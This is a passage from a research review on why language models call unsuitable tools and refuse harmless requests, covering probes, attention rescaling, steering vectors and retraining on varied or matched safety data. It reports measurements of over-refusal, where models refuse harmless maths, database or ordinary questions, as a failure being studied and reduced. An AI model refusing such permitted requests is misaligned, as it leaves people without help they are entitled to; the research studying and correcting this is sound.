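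The two errors also differ in frequency. According to the team's counts, Qwen3.5-4B called a tool on 60 per cent of the questions with a missing detail. Subtracting those calls and the warranted ones leaves 274 calls on the 1,295 questions for which no available tool was suitable, or 21 per cent. A single constant is therefore unlikely to describe both kinds of error equally well.

Reasoning reduced errors on missing details without removing the offset towards calling. When Qwen3.5-4B reasoned before answering, it asked for missing details in 59 per cent of cases instead of 36, and it made almost as many warranted calls. The neutral point barely moved, but the average margin on requests with missing details fell from −0.165 to −0.584, just past that point, so the change came from stronger evidence against calling. Without reasoning, then, the model had partly failed to notice the missing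 details, even if it also favoured calls.

The offset seems to exist before post-training, at least in this model. The pre-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B had a 96 per cent chance of calling a tool at m = 0, compared with 89 per cent for the chat version, and it called tools more often overall. This counts against Ross and colleagues' suspicion that the offset originated in post-training on tool-use data, though developers may also have included such data in pre-training.

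### Needing a tool and calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied questions that a model might be able to answer without a tool. They gave 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions to four Qwen3 and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. If it got a question wrong even once, the team counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then provided a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

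The models' tool calls didn't match their need for a tool on 27 to 54 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 31 to 42 per cent of the factual questions. Not all of these mismatches are serious mistakes, since a model that can multiply large numbers correctly ten times in a row may still reasonably use a calculator.

The direction of the error also varied. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38 per cent of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5 per cent. On the factual questions, it missed necessary calls more often than it made unnecessary ones (18 per cent against 13). Llama 3.2 3B missed necessary calls on 39 per cent of the arithmetic problems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no single bias explains the errors. A call offset might still exist in these models, but it would have to depend on the task or be too weak to decide many cases.

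Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the model needed the tool and another to detect whether it would call it. Both often worked, though the first was less successful on factual questions. In late layers, near the end of the prompt, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had detected the need correctly. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a similar result in six models. Its probes detected whether a tool was needed with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96, even when the model failed to act accordingly.

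"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what these probes detect. A probe could predict whether a model needs a calculator by detecting long numbers or several operations. The model has to represent these features to read the problem, but it might never use them to assess its own ability.

The perpendicular directions are weak evidence of a gap too. On the arithmetic problems, the published counts imply that needing the tool and calling it correlate at only −0.07 to 0.22, depending on the model. Probes trained on two such weakly correlated labels would probably point in different directions however the model decides. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that harm and refusal are separate, because they changed each signal and observed different effects.

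### Attention to the correct tool

A model can also call the wrong tool when the right one is available. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) tested whether this happens because the model overlooks the right tool. Three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each chose among several functions in 300 tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Chen averaged the last prompt token's attention across heads and layers and summed it over each tool's definition.

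The models chose wrongly in 198 of the 900 cases. In 80 per cent of these failures, the correct tool's definition received the most attention, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. The chosen tool's definition received more attention than the correct one's in only 10 per cent of failures. Chen concludes that the models attend to the right tool but still fail to choose it.

However, the models might not make many of these errors in practice. Chen inserted each function name at the start of a call and counted the name with the highest average log-probability as the model's choice. The models were right 78 per cent of the time by this method, but when they wrote their own calls on the same tasks, they named the right function 92.9 per cent of the time, making only about 64 errors in 900. So in at least 134 of the 198 failures, the model named the correct tool when it wrote the call itself.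 High attention to the correct tool is unsurprising in those cases.

Attention to a tool doesn't show that the model has judged it relevant, because the model has to read a tool's definition to reject it as well as to choose it. If the options were a Switch catalogue and a weather service, the PlayStation question would probably direct more attention to the catalogue because they share a topic, even though neither tool could answer it. When only one tool is available, as in SABEval, it would receive the most attention of any tool by default.

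Averaging over heads also hides differences in what they do. One head might compare the tool with the request while another copies the tool's name or reads its parameters, and the average combines their attention. Longer definitions can receive more attention just because they contain more tokens. Unlike contrastive attention attribution, raw attention doesn't measure any effect on the decision.

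Still, the correct tool's advantage in attention over the alternatives tended to be smaller in failures than in successes (AUC 0.79). Chen also found that artificially increasing attention to the correct tool's definition fixed 91 per cent of the failures, while putting the tool first or repeating it in the prompt fixed fewer than a fifth. This fits Chen's view that the correct tool has an advantage too small to determine the output. But the increase also covered the tool's name, which makes the name easier to copy. Increasing attention only to the rest of the definition fixed 44 per cent of the failures and broke 39 per cent of the choices that had been correct. Every task included a correct tool, so these results don't show what happens when the model should decline them all.

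### Reading the choice before the call

The model's choice among tools is also visible in its activations before it writes anything. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took two or three example requests for each tool and averaged the activations at the last prompt token to get a "tool vector". To predict which tool a new request needs, they pick the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's activation at that token.

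If a request is nearly as similar to the second-closest tool as to the closest, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.82 for instance, the model may choose wrongly. Using the gap between these two similarities to separate wrong calls from correct ones gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models tested on BFCL. This was better than comparing the probabilities of the tools' first tokens in three of the four models, but only about as good as scoring every tool's full name. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the estimates are imprecise. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract claims that wrong calls were 14 to 21 times as common among requests with the smallest gaps as among those with the largest, but this figure should be treated with the same caution.

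The prediction may depend mostly on the topic of the request. A separate text encoder, which saw only the request and not the model's activations, identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did on BFCL, and better in two of three models on a set of ten similar tools. A request about rain will be close to the weather tool's vector whether the model has chosen that tool or only represented the topic.

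Interventions show that the vectors contain more than this. Adding the difference between two tool vectors to the activations changed the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs across eight models. It also worked in about half the pairs of airline tools, which all share a topic. At the last layer, the added vector could change the call just by making the target tool's name more likely. When Wu and colleagues removed that part of the vector, the rest had almost no effect at the last layer but still produced 92 to 100 per cent of the changes at selected middle layers. So part of the choice seems to exist before the model converts it into a tool name.

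There is less evidence that the models know the right tool when they choose the wrong one. The ICML abstract reports that the right tool could be identified from the activations of base models, which have no instruction tuning, in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, but the models wrote it in only 2 to 10 per cent. The revised paper finds this gap in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen3-4B, whose base version writes calls well. Instruction-tuned models name the right tool more often than the tool vectors identify it, so this method does not show that chat models know the right tool when they fail to name it.

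The method also has trouble with tools as similar as those in SABEval. The vectors for sending an email and sending a message were nearly parallel, and steering never changed the choice from one to the other. Because the method always selects the nearest tool, it cannot indicate that every tool is irrelevant.

### Looking for recognition in wrong calls

SABEval's requests, paired with either the irrelevant tool or its suitable replacement, could provide a more direct test. A researcher could take only the cases in which the model calls the tool, train a probe to separate relevant tools from irrelevant ones, and test it on subjects that weren't in its training data. Because every case would end in a call, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting that a call was coming. If it succeeded, the activations would contain information about irrelevance even during wrong calls, and ablating that information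 would show whether it had made the call less likely. If the probe failed, the model probably either didn't encode the mismatch or encoded it in a form the probe couldn't read.

The closest evidence so far is Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B's semantic route was weaker when the model wrongly called a tool than when it correctly declined. A weaker but still active check, combined with stronger support for a call, fits this finding better than either account in its simplest form. If the model had fully recognised the irrelevance and then overridden it, the route should have been about as strong in both cases. The earlier doubts about how the team selected the links also apply here.

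## What happens when the competing signals are adjusted

If a model calls an irrelevant tool because support for the call outweighs a weak check, researchers should be able to change the outcome by strengthening the check, weakening the support, canceling a constant preference for calling, or retraining the model so that the form of a request no longer predicts the right action. They could make similar changes to refusal. Researchers have tried all of these, and most attempts reduced the error they targeted.

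A drop in wrong tool calls or over-refusal is weak evidence by itself, because making a model less likely to call any tool will reduce wrong calls, and making it less likely to refuse any request will reduce over-refusal. A harder test is whether the model still calls suitable tools and refuses harmful requests.

### Rescaling the attention routes

Liu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights in their semantic and structural routes by a constant:

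new α = ρ × α

A value of ρ above 1 strengthens a link, and a value below 1 weakens it. With ρ = 1.5, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6, so the head passes on 50% more of what it reads from that part of the prompt. When the team scaled one route at a time, strengthening the semantic route lowered Qwen3-8B's call rate and strengthening the structural route raised it. These directions were expected because the team had selected the links for their estimated effect on the choice to call a tool.

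To reduce wrong calls, the team then strengthened the semantic route and weakened the structural one at the same time. They tried five values of ρ from 1.1 to 1.5 for the semantic route and five from 0.5 to 0.9 for the structural route, giving 25 combinations per model. A combination had to cut wrong calls on validation cases by at least 60 per cent while leaving calls to suitable tools nearly unchanged. Of those that passed, the team kept the one with the lowest sum of wrong calls and missed calls.

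The rule as printed limits the *increase* in calls to suitable tools to 3 per cent. More such calls would be an improvement, so the team must have meant a decrease. They relaxed the limit to 6 per cent for Qwen3-4B because no combination passed at 3 per cent. If the limit was on decreases, every combination that fixed most of that model's errors also reduced its calls to suitable tools by more than 3 per cent.

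The table shows the results on held-out cases with one added parameter. The prompt instruction told the model to say when no tool could be used. ACEBench measures whether a model chooses the right tools and fills in their parameters correctly.

| Model | Wrong calls, unchanged (%) | With prompt instruction (%) | With rescaling (%) | ACEBench, one tool: before → after rescaling | ACEBench, several tools: before → after rescaling |
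|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 42.2 | 14.3 | 65 → 63 | 60 → 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 34.3 | 6.5 | 71 → 67 | 62 → 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.5 | 33.4 | 7.3 | 68 → 68 | 62 → 63 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 51.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 90 → 89 | 81 → 79 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 15.5 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 84 → 83 | 76 → 75 |

Rescaling worked far better than the instruction in every model, but it only weakened the bias. Wrong calls still rose with the number of matching details. With four added parameters, the rescaled models made wrong calls in 11.1 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 36.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

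The ACEBench scores show that the models did not simply stop calling tools. They are weaker evidence of whether a rescaled model can still tell a PlayStation catalogue from a Switch catalogue. The best test would be to measure how often the model calls the suitable sibling tool on held-out requests, but the main results don't include this rate. Another useful control would be to strengthen links that oppose a call regardless of what the tool does. If that worked just as well, finding the links did not require the contrast between relevant and irrelevant tools.

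Liu and colleagues tried two other methods on Qwen3-8B. Adding one worked example of a correct decline to the prompt, with the full tool definition, question and reply, raised the rate of wrong calls from 51.6 to 84.1 per cent. A short description of the same kind of mistake lowered it only to 49.4 per cent. The team suggests that a second complete pairing of tool and question strengthens the structural bias, but they used a single randomly chosen example, so the result may depend on that choice.

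Fine-tuning lowered wrong calls to 2.5 per cent, below the rate for rescaling. But a model that never called tools would also make no errors on SABEval. The team reports no ACEBench scores for the fine-tuned model, so the effect of fine-tuning on warranted calls is unknown.

### Cancelling the preference for calling

Liu and colleagues changed how strongly particular links count. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi and colleagues instead tried to cancel the constant offset they had estimated. In their fitted curve, σ(βm + β₀), they looked for a shift δ in the margin m that has the same effect as setting β₀ to zero:

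β(m + δ) + β₀ = βm

βδ = −β₀

δ = −β₀/β

This is the neutral point, so for Qwen3.5-4B the method lowers every margin by 0.533. Requests with balanced evidence then have an even chance of producing a tool call.

The team couldn't set the margin directly, so they added a vector to the residual stream at one layer. The vector subtracted the directions of the strongest call features and added those of the strongest no-call features, with 80 per cent of the shift coming from the call features. They estimated the offset on one part of When2Call and tested the vector on another, averaging the results over six versions of the vector with 5 to 30 features of each type.

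| Model | Calls when a call is warranted (%) | Asks when a detail is missing (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8 | 37.8 → 51.1 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7 | 37.6 → 54.6 | +5.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6 → 89.8 | 2.3 → 9.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2 → 99.2 | 5.6 → 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7 → 86.7 | 34.7 → 45.9 | +2.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0 → 89.9 | 41.7 → 45.8 | +0.8 |

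Five of the six models asked for missing details more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Five kept their accuracy on warranted calls within 5 points of the original. These two groups differ, although Shi and colleagues describe them as the same five models. Gemma 3 1B asked for missing details 7 points more often but lost 9 points of accuracy on warranted calls, while Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on either measure. Only the Qwen and Ministral models asked for missing details more often and stayed within 5 points on warranted calls.

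A plain instruction to ask before acting when details are missing had a much larger effect than steering, for better and worse. With it, Qwen3.5-4B asked for missing details 77 per cent of the time but made only 68 per cent of the warranted calls. In Ministral 3 8B, the instruction cut the share of warranted calls it made from 92 to 36 per cent. Steering's smaller correction is easier to control.

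Steering mostly disrupted calls the models had the least evidence for. Across the five models other than Gemma 3 1B, it turned 262 of 6,137 warranted calls into something else, and 97 per cent of these were in the half with the lower margins. In the remaining calls, the accuracy of function names and arguments changed by only 0.3 points on average. Steering harmed Gemma 3 1B much more. Even a weaker version of the steering, with six features per side, removed 24 per cent of the model's warranted calls, and the share of remaining calls with the right function and arguments fell from 25 to 4 per cent.

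These results show that the features influence the decision, but are weaker evidence for the offset. A transfer test on 100 ACEBench requests compared several interventions in the four Qwen and Ministral models. The calibrated vector raised the average share of correct requests for missing details from 58.5 to 71.5 per cent, while accuracy on warranted calls fell from 97.5 to 96.0 per cent. Strengthening the no-call features by half gave 69.0 and 97.0 per cent, and using a simple difference between average activations gave 69.0 and 96.5 per cent. With so few requests, the gaps between the methods could be noise. A moderate push against calling seems to be enough, whether or not its size matches an estimated offset.

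Steering also left many errors uncorrected. Qwen3.5-9B, the most successful case, still failed to ask for the missing detail 45 per cent of the time. Either the vector did not fully cancel the offset or the models often have too little internal evidence that anything is missing. The earlier comparison of reasoning modes supports the second explanation, at least for Qwen3.5-4B. Reasoning also improved that model's rate of asking more than steering did, with fewer warranted calls lost, although the model generated many more tokens.

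A constant push against calling tools helps only where the main problem is calling them too often. It would probably harm a model such as Llama 3.2 3B, which already missed many necessary calls on arithmetic. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* showed that steering can also raise call rates. Shi and colleagues suggest that their offset could let operators adjust, in either direction, how readily a model acts before it checks with the user.

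### Safety examples in varied grammar

The most direct attempts to separate the effects of form and action on refusal change the training data. Klerings and colleagues tested whether safety examples written mostly as commands teach a model to refuse commands specifically. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B so that earlier refusal training could not affect the result, and trained it on a tenth of the data from the first stage of Tulu-3's post-training. They also cut the proportion of safety examples from 10 to 1 per cent to limit over-refusal.

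One version had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased as commands, and one had safety examples in varied grammatical forms. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
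| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Built around a noun | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety examples phrased as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands but hardly changed the rate for conditionals (first two columns). Examples in varied grammatical forms reduced the rate to about 10 per cent for most forms, and the average across all eight fell from 41 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the grammar of the safety examples helps to cause the model's sensitivity to grammatical form.

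Retraining with varied grammar reduced the rate for conditional requests from 85 to 8 per cent, but the rate for commands rose from zero to 23 per cent. The worst-case rate therefore fell to 23 per cent, not to 8 per cent as Klerings and colleagues claim. They attribute the rise to the smaller number of safety examples phrased as commands, combined with the many ordinary commands that the model learned to follow. Refusal still depended on grammar after the retraining, though less strongly, and commands replaced conditional requests as the form with the worst results.

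Scores for general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and common sense stayed within about 3 points of those for the version trained on commands. The main comparison leaves out harmless requests. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would also give fewer harmful answers, so a measure of over-refusal would strengthen the results.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

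Xue and colleagues addressed over-refusal by reusing their refusal triggers, the harmless wording left over from harmful requests. They paired 248 triggers with helpful replies and trained models on these pairs alongside the harmful requests and refusals. For instance, a model that learns to refuse a request for a fake testimonial video also learns to help with an honest one. For comparison, they used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a standard training set.

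The next table shows the results for the Llama 3 model that started with few refusals.

| Test | Before training | With generic data | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user questions refused (%) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused (%) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Grade-school maths problems refused (%) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries refused (%) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
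| Difficult harmless requests from OR-Bench refused (%) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered (%) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful JailbreakBench requests answered (%) | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful HEx-PHI requests answered (%) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal compared with the generic data, despite being almost a hundred times smaller. But the model also answered harmful requests more often. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 25.3 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests with matched data and 8.2 per cent with generic data.

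The paper's results for ordinary fine-tuning don't support its further claim that the method lowers refusals of harmless requests below the starting level. Across the two models trained this way, nine of the ten refusal rates rose and none fell. With the other training methods, two of ten fell. Several of the starting models already refused few harmless requests, so matching their original rates would be difficult.

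The comparison with Alpaca changes both the number and the content of the harmless examples, so a test with paraphrased triggers gives better evidence that the content matters. Training on level 2 paraphrases instead of the triggers raised refusals of ordinary questions from 21 to 55 per cent, and the more distant level 3 paraphrases raised them to 60 per cent. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0 to about 4 per cent in both cases. Harmless examples closer to the triggers therefore seem to make the model refuse a narrower range of requests, at the risk of answering more harmful ones.

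### Refusing without a stock phrase

Both of those methods change the requests in the training data, whereas Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the replies. A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and varied which parts of the reply they included.

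They then tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct and on harmless prompts with alarming words from XSTest and OKTest. All figures are percentages of requests answered, so lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Model and safety replies | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
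|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale naming the requested action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal and rationale | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B, rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B, rationale naming the requested action | 6 | 8 | 83 | 85 |

The models trained on rationales without the stock refusal still turned away most harmful requests by explaining the danger, and they answered many more harmless ones. On four sets of adversarial harmful requests, they did about as well on average as the models trained on full refusals. General abilities showed no consistent loss. Without the refusal statements, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 6 points lower, while Mistral's was 4 points higher.

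The fixed opening may matter more than its refusing words. When Kim and Kim opened the rationales with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the XSTest prompts, nearly as few as with a stock refusal. It answered 55 per cent when they used fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, and moving the statement to the end raised the figure to 60. With a fixed opening, the model may learn to choose between a safety reply and an ordinary one at the first token, using whatever cue is easiest to detect.

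In another experiment, Kim and Kim tied the stock refusal to one word at a time, such as "shoot". They added the refusal only to safety examples whose request contained that word, and used rationales alone for the others. They then tested harmless questions containing the word. Llama answered 72 per cent of the "shoot" questions, compared with 88 per cent after training with rationales alone and 88 to 90 per cent when the refusal was tied to a different word. The effects for "kill", "drug" and "steal" were smaller, at 6 to 12 percentage points. With 50 questions per word, the smallest effect is a difference of three questions, but the "shoot" result is direct evidence that training can attach refusal to a word.

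Researchers can also reduce over-refusal at run time. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) proposes ablating a single vector to do this. That vector would have to differ from the general refusal direction, because removing the general direction also stops models from refusing harmful requests. Kim and Kim tested SCANS, an activation-steering method, on their own Llama models. In the model trained on full refusals, it raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39 to 52 per cent. Training on rationales had a larger effect, raising the share to 71 per cent without SCANS and 74 per cent with it.

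The same idea partly works without any training. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt containing a few example conversations, two of them about safety. Leaving the stock refusals out of those two raised the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 52 to 81 per cent, while harmful answers rose by 2 to 3 points. A model trained or prompted this way may refuse without a recognisable opening phrase, so researchers could no longer measure refusal from the first token.

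### What each method needs and what it costs

The methods differ in when their costs arise and in which side effects the teams measured.

| Method | Preparation | Needed at run time | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rescaling | Finding the links and searching for scaling values | Access to attention weights and the boundaries of each part of the prompt | Choosing tools and filling parameters |
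| Counter-bias steering | A sparse autoencoder, labelled replies and a fitted curve | One vector addition per token | Warranted calls, their content and the fluency of replies |
| Varied grammar | Rewritten safety requests and retraining | Nothing | General abilities |
| Trigger-matched data | Extracted triggers, helpful replies and retraining | Nothing | Harmful requests answered |
| Rationales without refusals | Edited safety replies and retraining | Nothing | Harmful requests answered and general abilities |

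Steering takes fairly little compute to prepare. Shi and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about four hours on one GPU. An operator can also adjust the strength of steering or rescaling, or switch either off, without changing the model's weights. Rescaling is harder to fit into existing software, because many fast implementations of attention never store the full set of attention weights. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so someone who uses a commercial model through an interface can only change the prompt. Retraining adds no computation to each reply, but a developer can't readily adjust the result for a particular task.

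Neither tool-use method has results for long conversations with several tool calls, where a wrong call can affect every later step. The teams working on tool calls also did not report whether their changes affected refusal of harmful requests, nor did the teams working on refusal report any effect on tool calls. Such effects are plausible in Qwen3, where the empty reasoning block seems to matter for both decisions. Running harmful requests through the rescaled Qwen3 models would be an easy way to check.

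## How well the experiments justify the labels "semantic" and "structural"

Liu and colleagues rescaled two small sets of attention links in five models, and wrong tool calls on SABEval cases with one added parameter fell by at least three quarters in each model. This shows that the links affect tool calls, but not that one set checks relevance and the other matches parameters, because rescaling would work equally well if those names were wrong. Research on refusal has the same problem, since teams have named directions and features after harm, persona or commands because those directions and features respond to a contrast in the prompts and change the model's behaviour.

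Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem is common in mechanistic interpretability. They distinguish validation, which records what changed after an intervention, from identification, which explains why that change is evidence for one particular mechanism. Identification always depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one and say what follows if it fails. Activation patching, for example, depends on assuming that the chosen components include every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel route, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest.

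Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined. Their audit of 30 papers adds little, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper contained such a section. But Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on these counts.

### What a contrast can establish

The semantic route consists of links that favour declining more strongly when the tool is irrelevant than when it is relevant. A link that compares the tool with the user's goal would pass this test. So would a link that only carries the words "Nintendo Switch" to the user's question for a later layer to compare, or one that passes on a decision the model has already made.

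Contrastive attention attribution rules out some alternatives because it averages over cases on many subjects. A link that responded only to the word "Switch", for example, would be unlikely to score highly. A high-scoring link probably depends on how the tool relates to the request, or on something that follows from that relation. But the relation could be as simple as whether the same product name appears in both.

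Calling a component "semantic" or "structural" is a claim about what it computes, and supporting that claim requires cases where the proposed computation and the alternatives predict different results. Zhao and colleagues tested such cases for harm and refusal with their reply inversion task, but no one has run an equivalent test on the tool-use routes.

### Sorting cases by their outcome

Liu and colleagues also found that the structural route was stronger, and the semantic route weaker, when a chat model wrongly called a tool than when it correctly declined. This finding can't confirm the labels, as a simple model with invented numbers shows.

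Suppose two internal signals vary independently between prompts, each with a strength of 1 or 3. One promotes a call and the other opposes it. The model follows the stronger signal and chooses at random when they are equal. The averages are then:

| | Promoting signal | Opposing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that lead to a call | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompts that lead to a decline | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Liu and colleagues report this pattern, but the calculation doesn't involve parameters or relevance. The promoting signal could be a response to a shared topic, and the opposing signal could be a general reluctance to call tools. Any two signals that push the decision in opposite directions will produce this pattern once a researcher sorts the cases by outcome.

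Researchers in this field often select prompts by how the model responded, partly because patching a decision requires two runs that end differently. Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts in which changing the verb changed the decision, and Klerings and colleagues searched for grammar features only in harmful requests that the model had answered. This is a reasonable way to find candidate components, but to test what those components compute, researchers need to group prompts by something they control, such as parameter fit, and keep every prompt regardless of the model's response.

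### What ablation and gradients can miss

Setting an attention weight to zero removes everything the link carries, including information unrelated to the contrast. It also leaves the head's remaining weights summing to less than 1, which never happens when the model runs normally, so some of the measured effect may come from disturbing the network. Replacing the link's contribution with one from a matched run is usually a better test, because it changes only what differs between the two runs.

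Estimating the effect from a gradient adds another source of error. Suppose a link sends 1.5 units into a component whose output can't exceed 1. Removing the link lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the link is essential. But reducing the input slightly from 1.5 doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

Actually ablating links can fail in a similar way. If two links each send 1 unit into a component whose output is capped at 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both appear unimportant. Liu and colleagues directly measured the effect of zeroing their 100 highest-scoring links. This can expose links that the gradient method scored too high, but not important links that it scored too low to make the list.

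Gong and colleagues partly address the gradient problem by averaging gradients along a path between the "write" and "discuss" runs. Their results also show how much a component's importance depends on the test. The 18 components could restore the full difference in score while the rest of the network was working, but they recovered none of it when the team kept only 2,000 connections active, even though those connections included all 18.

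These components also seem less necessary in larger models. The team found a similar set in each of four Qwen3 models and replaced its outputs on "write" prompts with those from "discuss" prompts. The difference in score fell by 98 per cent in the 1.7B model, 83 per cent in the 4B, 60 per cent in the 8B and 41 per cent in the 14B. Larger models may have more alternative routes, or a set of about 20 components may be a smaller part of the computation. Either way, an explanation based on a few components in a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

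Sparse features have a similar problem. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. A "command" feature may therefore split into several features or disappear when researchers train another autoencoder. Amplifying the feature still shows that its direction affects refusal, but not that the model treats commands as a single unit.

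### Heads that match in several ways

The terms "semantic" and "structural" may also not correspond to a real division among the model's attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying what heads do across ordinary text and demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One common type is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head attends to that B at the next A and makes B more likely as the next token. The team also found "fuzzy" induction heads, which need only an approximate match. Some match words with their translations or opposites, which depends on meaning. Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another, which depends on structure.

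The team doesn't claim that any one head does all of this. But in the example it traced most closely, only the matching step was fuzzy. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after the rhyming word "dream", then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Matching by meaning and by structure could therefore use the same operation with different inputs. In a tool prompt, heads of this type might connect "PlayStation" with a tool's name and "Canadian" with its region parameter.

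A single head can also have unrelated functions. Earlier work had identified a head that helps track the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. Even the description "years" was incomplete, because the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The team found this limit only by trying one year after another. Liu and colleagues found their routes in prompts with a fixed format, so the labels describe at most what those links do in such prompts.

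Another head is closer to what a relevance check would need. The team wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. So a head can respond directly to a mismatch in meaning, although this one behaved less consistently in ordinary text and the team doesn't consider its account of the head complete.

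These sentences could provide a useful test for Qwen3-8B. If heads in the semantic route also picked out the foreign city, they would be detecting mismatches even where there was no tool to call or decline. That would be better evidence for the label "semantic" than another change in the call rate. A negative result would be weaker evidence against the label, since a head might detect only the mismatches that matter for tools.

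### Attention or MLP layers

Liu and colleagues trace the decision through attention, while Gong and colleagues find that MLP layers contribute 77.7 per cent of the growth along the tool-call vector in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B. In the four other models for which Gong and colleagues report the comparison, the MLP contribution is 2.1 to 7.5 times that of attention. The two studies measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict about where in the model the decision occurs.

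Contrastive attention attribution scores only attention links. If a link carries "Nintendo" to a position where an MLP layer uses it to make a call less likely, the link gets credit for the whole effect and the MLP layer gets none. Gong and colleagues' measure has the opposite limitation, because it credits the MLP layer for what it adds at the last position, although attention must first have brought the information there. The 77.7 per cent figure is also a share of only one signal in four layers, so it doesn't measure how much of the decision the MLP layers account for.

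The comparison also depends on how researchers count components. Wu and colleagues, studying tool vectors, swapped the outputs of single components between requests for different tools. In Qwen3-4B, the summed effect of all the attention heads was nearly eight times that of the MLP layers, but the model has 1,152 heads and only 36 MLP layers. The five strongest heads had about the same effect as the five strongest MLP layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest heads had two to three times the effect of the strongest MLP layers. These results concern which tool the model chooses, so they may not apply to whether it calls one.

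The tool-call vector doesn't fully settle the question either. On "discuss" prompts, the earlier swap of MLP outputs seemed to act entirely through the activation's position along this vector. In the reverse test, "write" prompts still produced calls in 93 per cent of cases after the swap. When the team restored everything except the position along the vector, the rate fell to 58 per cent. The position was the same in both conditions, so other parts of the activation must also affect the decision.

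It therefore makes little sense to locate the decision in either attention or the MLP layers alone. Plausibly, attention brings the details together, MLP layers turn them into a signal for or against a call, and later components of both types convert that signal into a token. Researchers could test this by weakening the semantic links and measuring which MLP contributions change.

### Whether refusing harm and declining a tool share a mechanism

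Gong and colleagues compare the suppression of tool calls to refusal because in both, something in the request overrides a strong default. This is only an analogy, because their experiments include no harmful requests.

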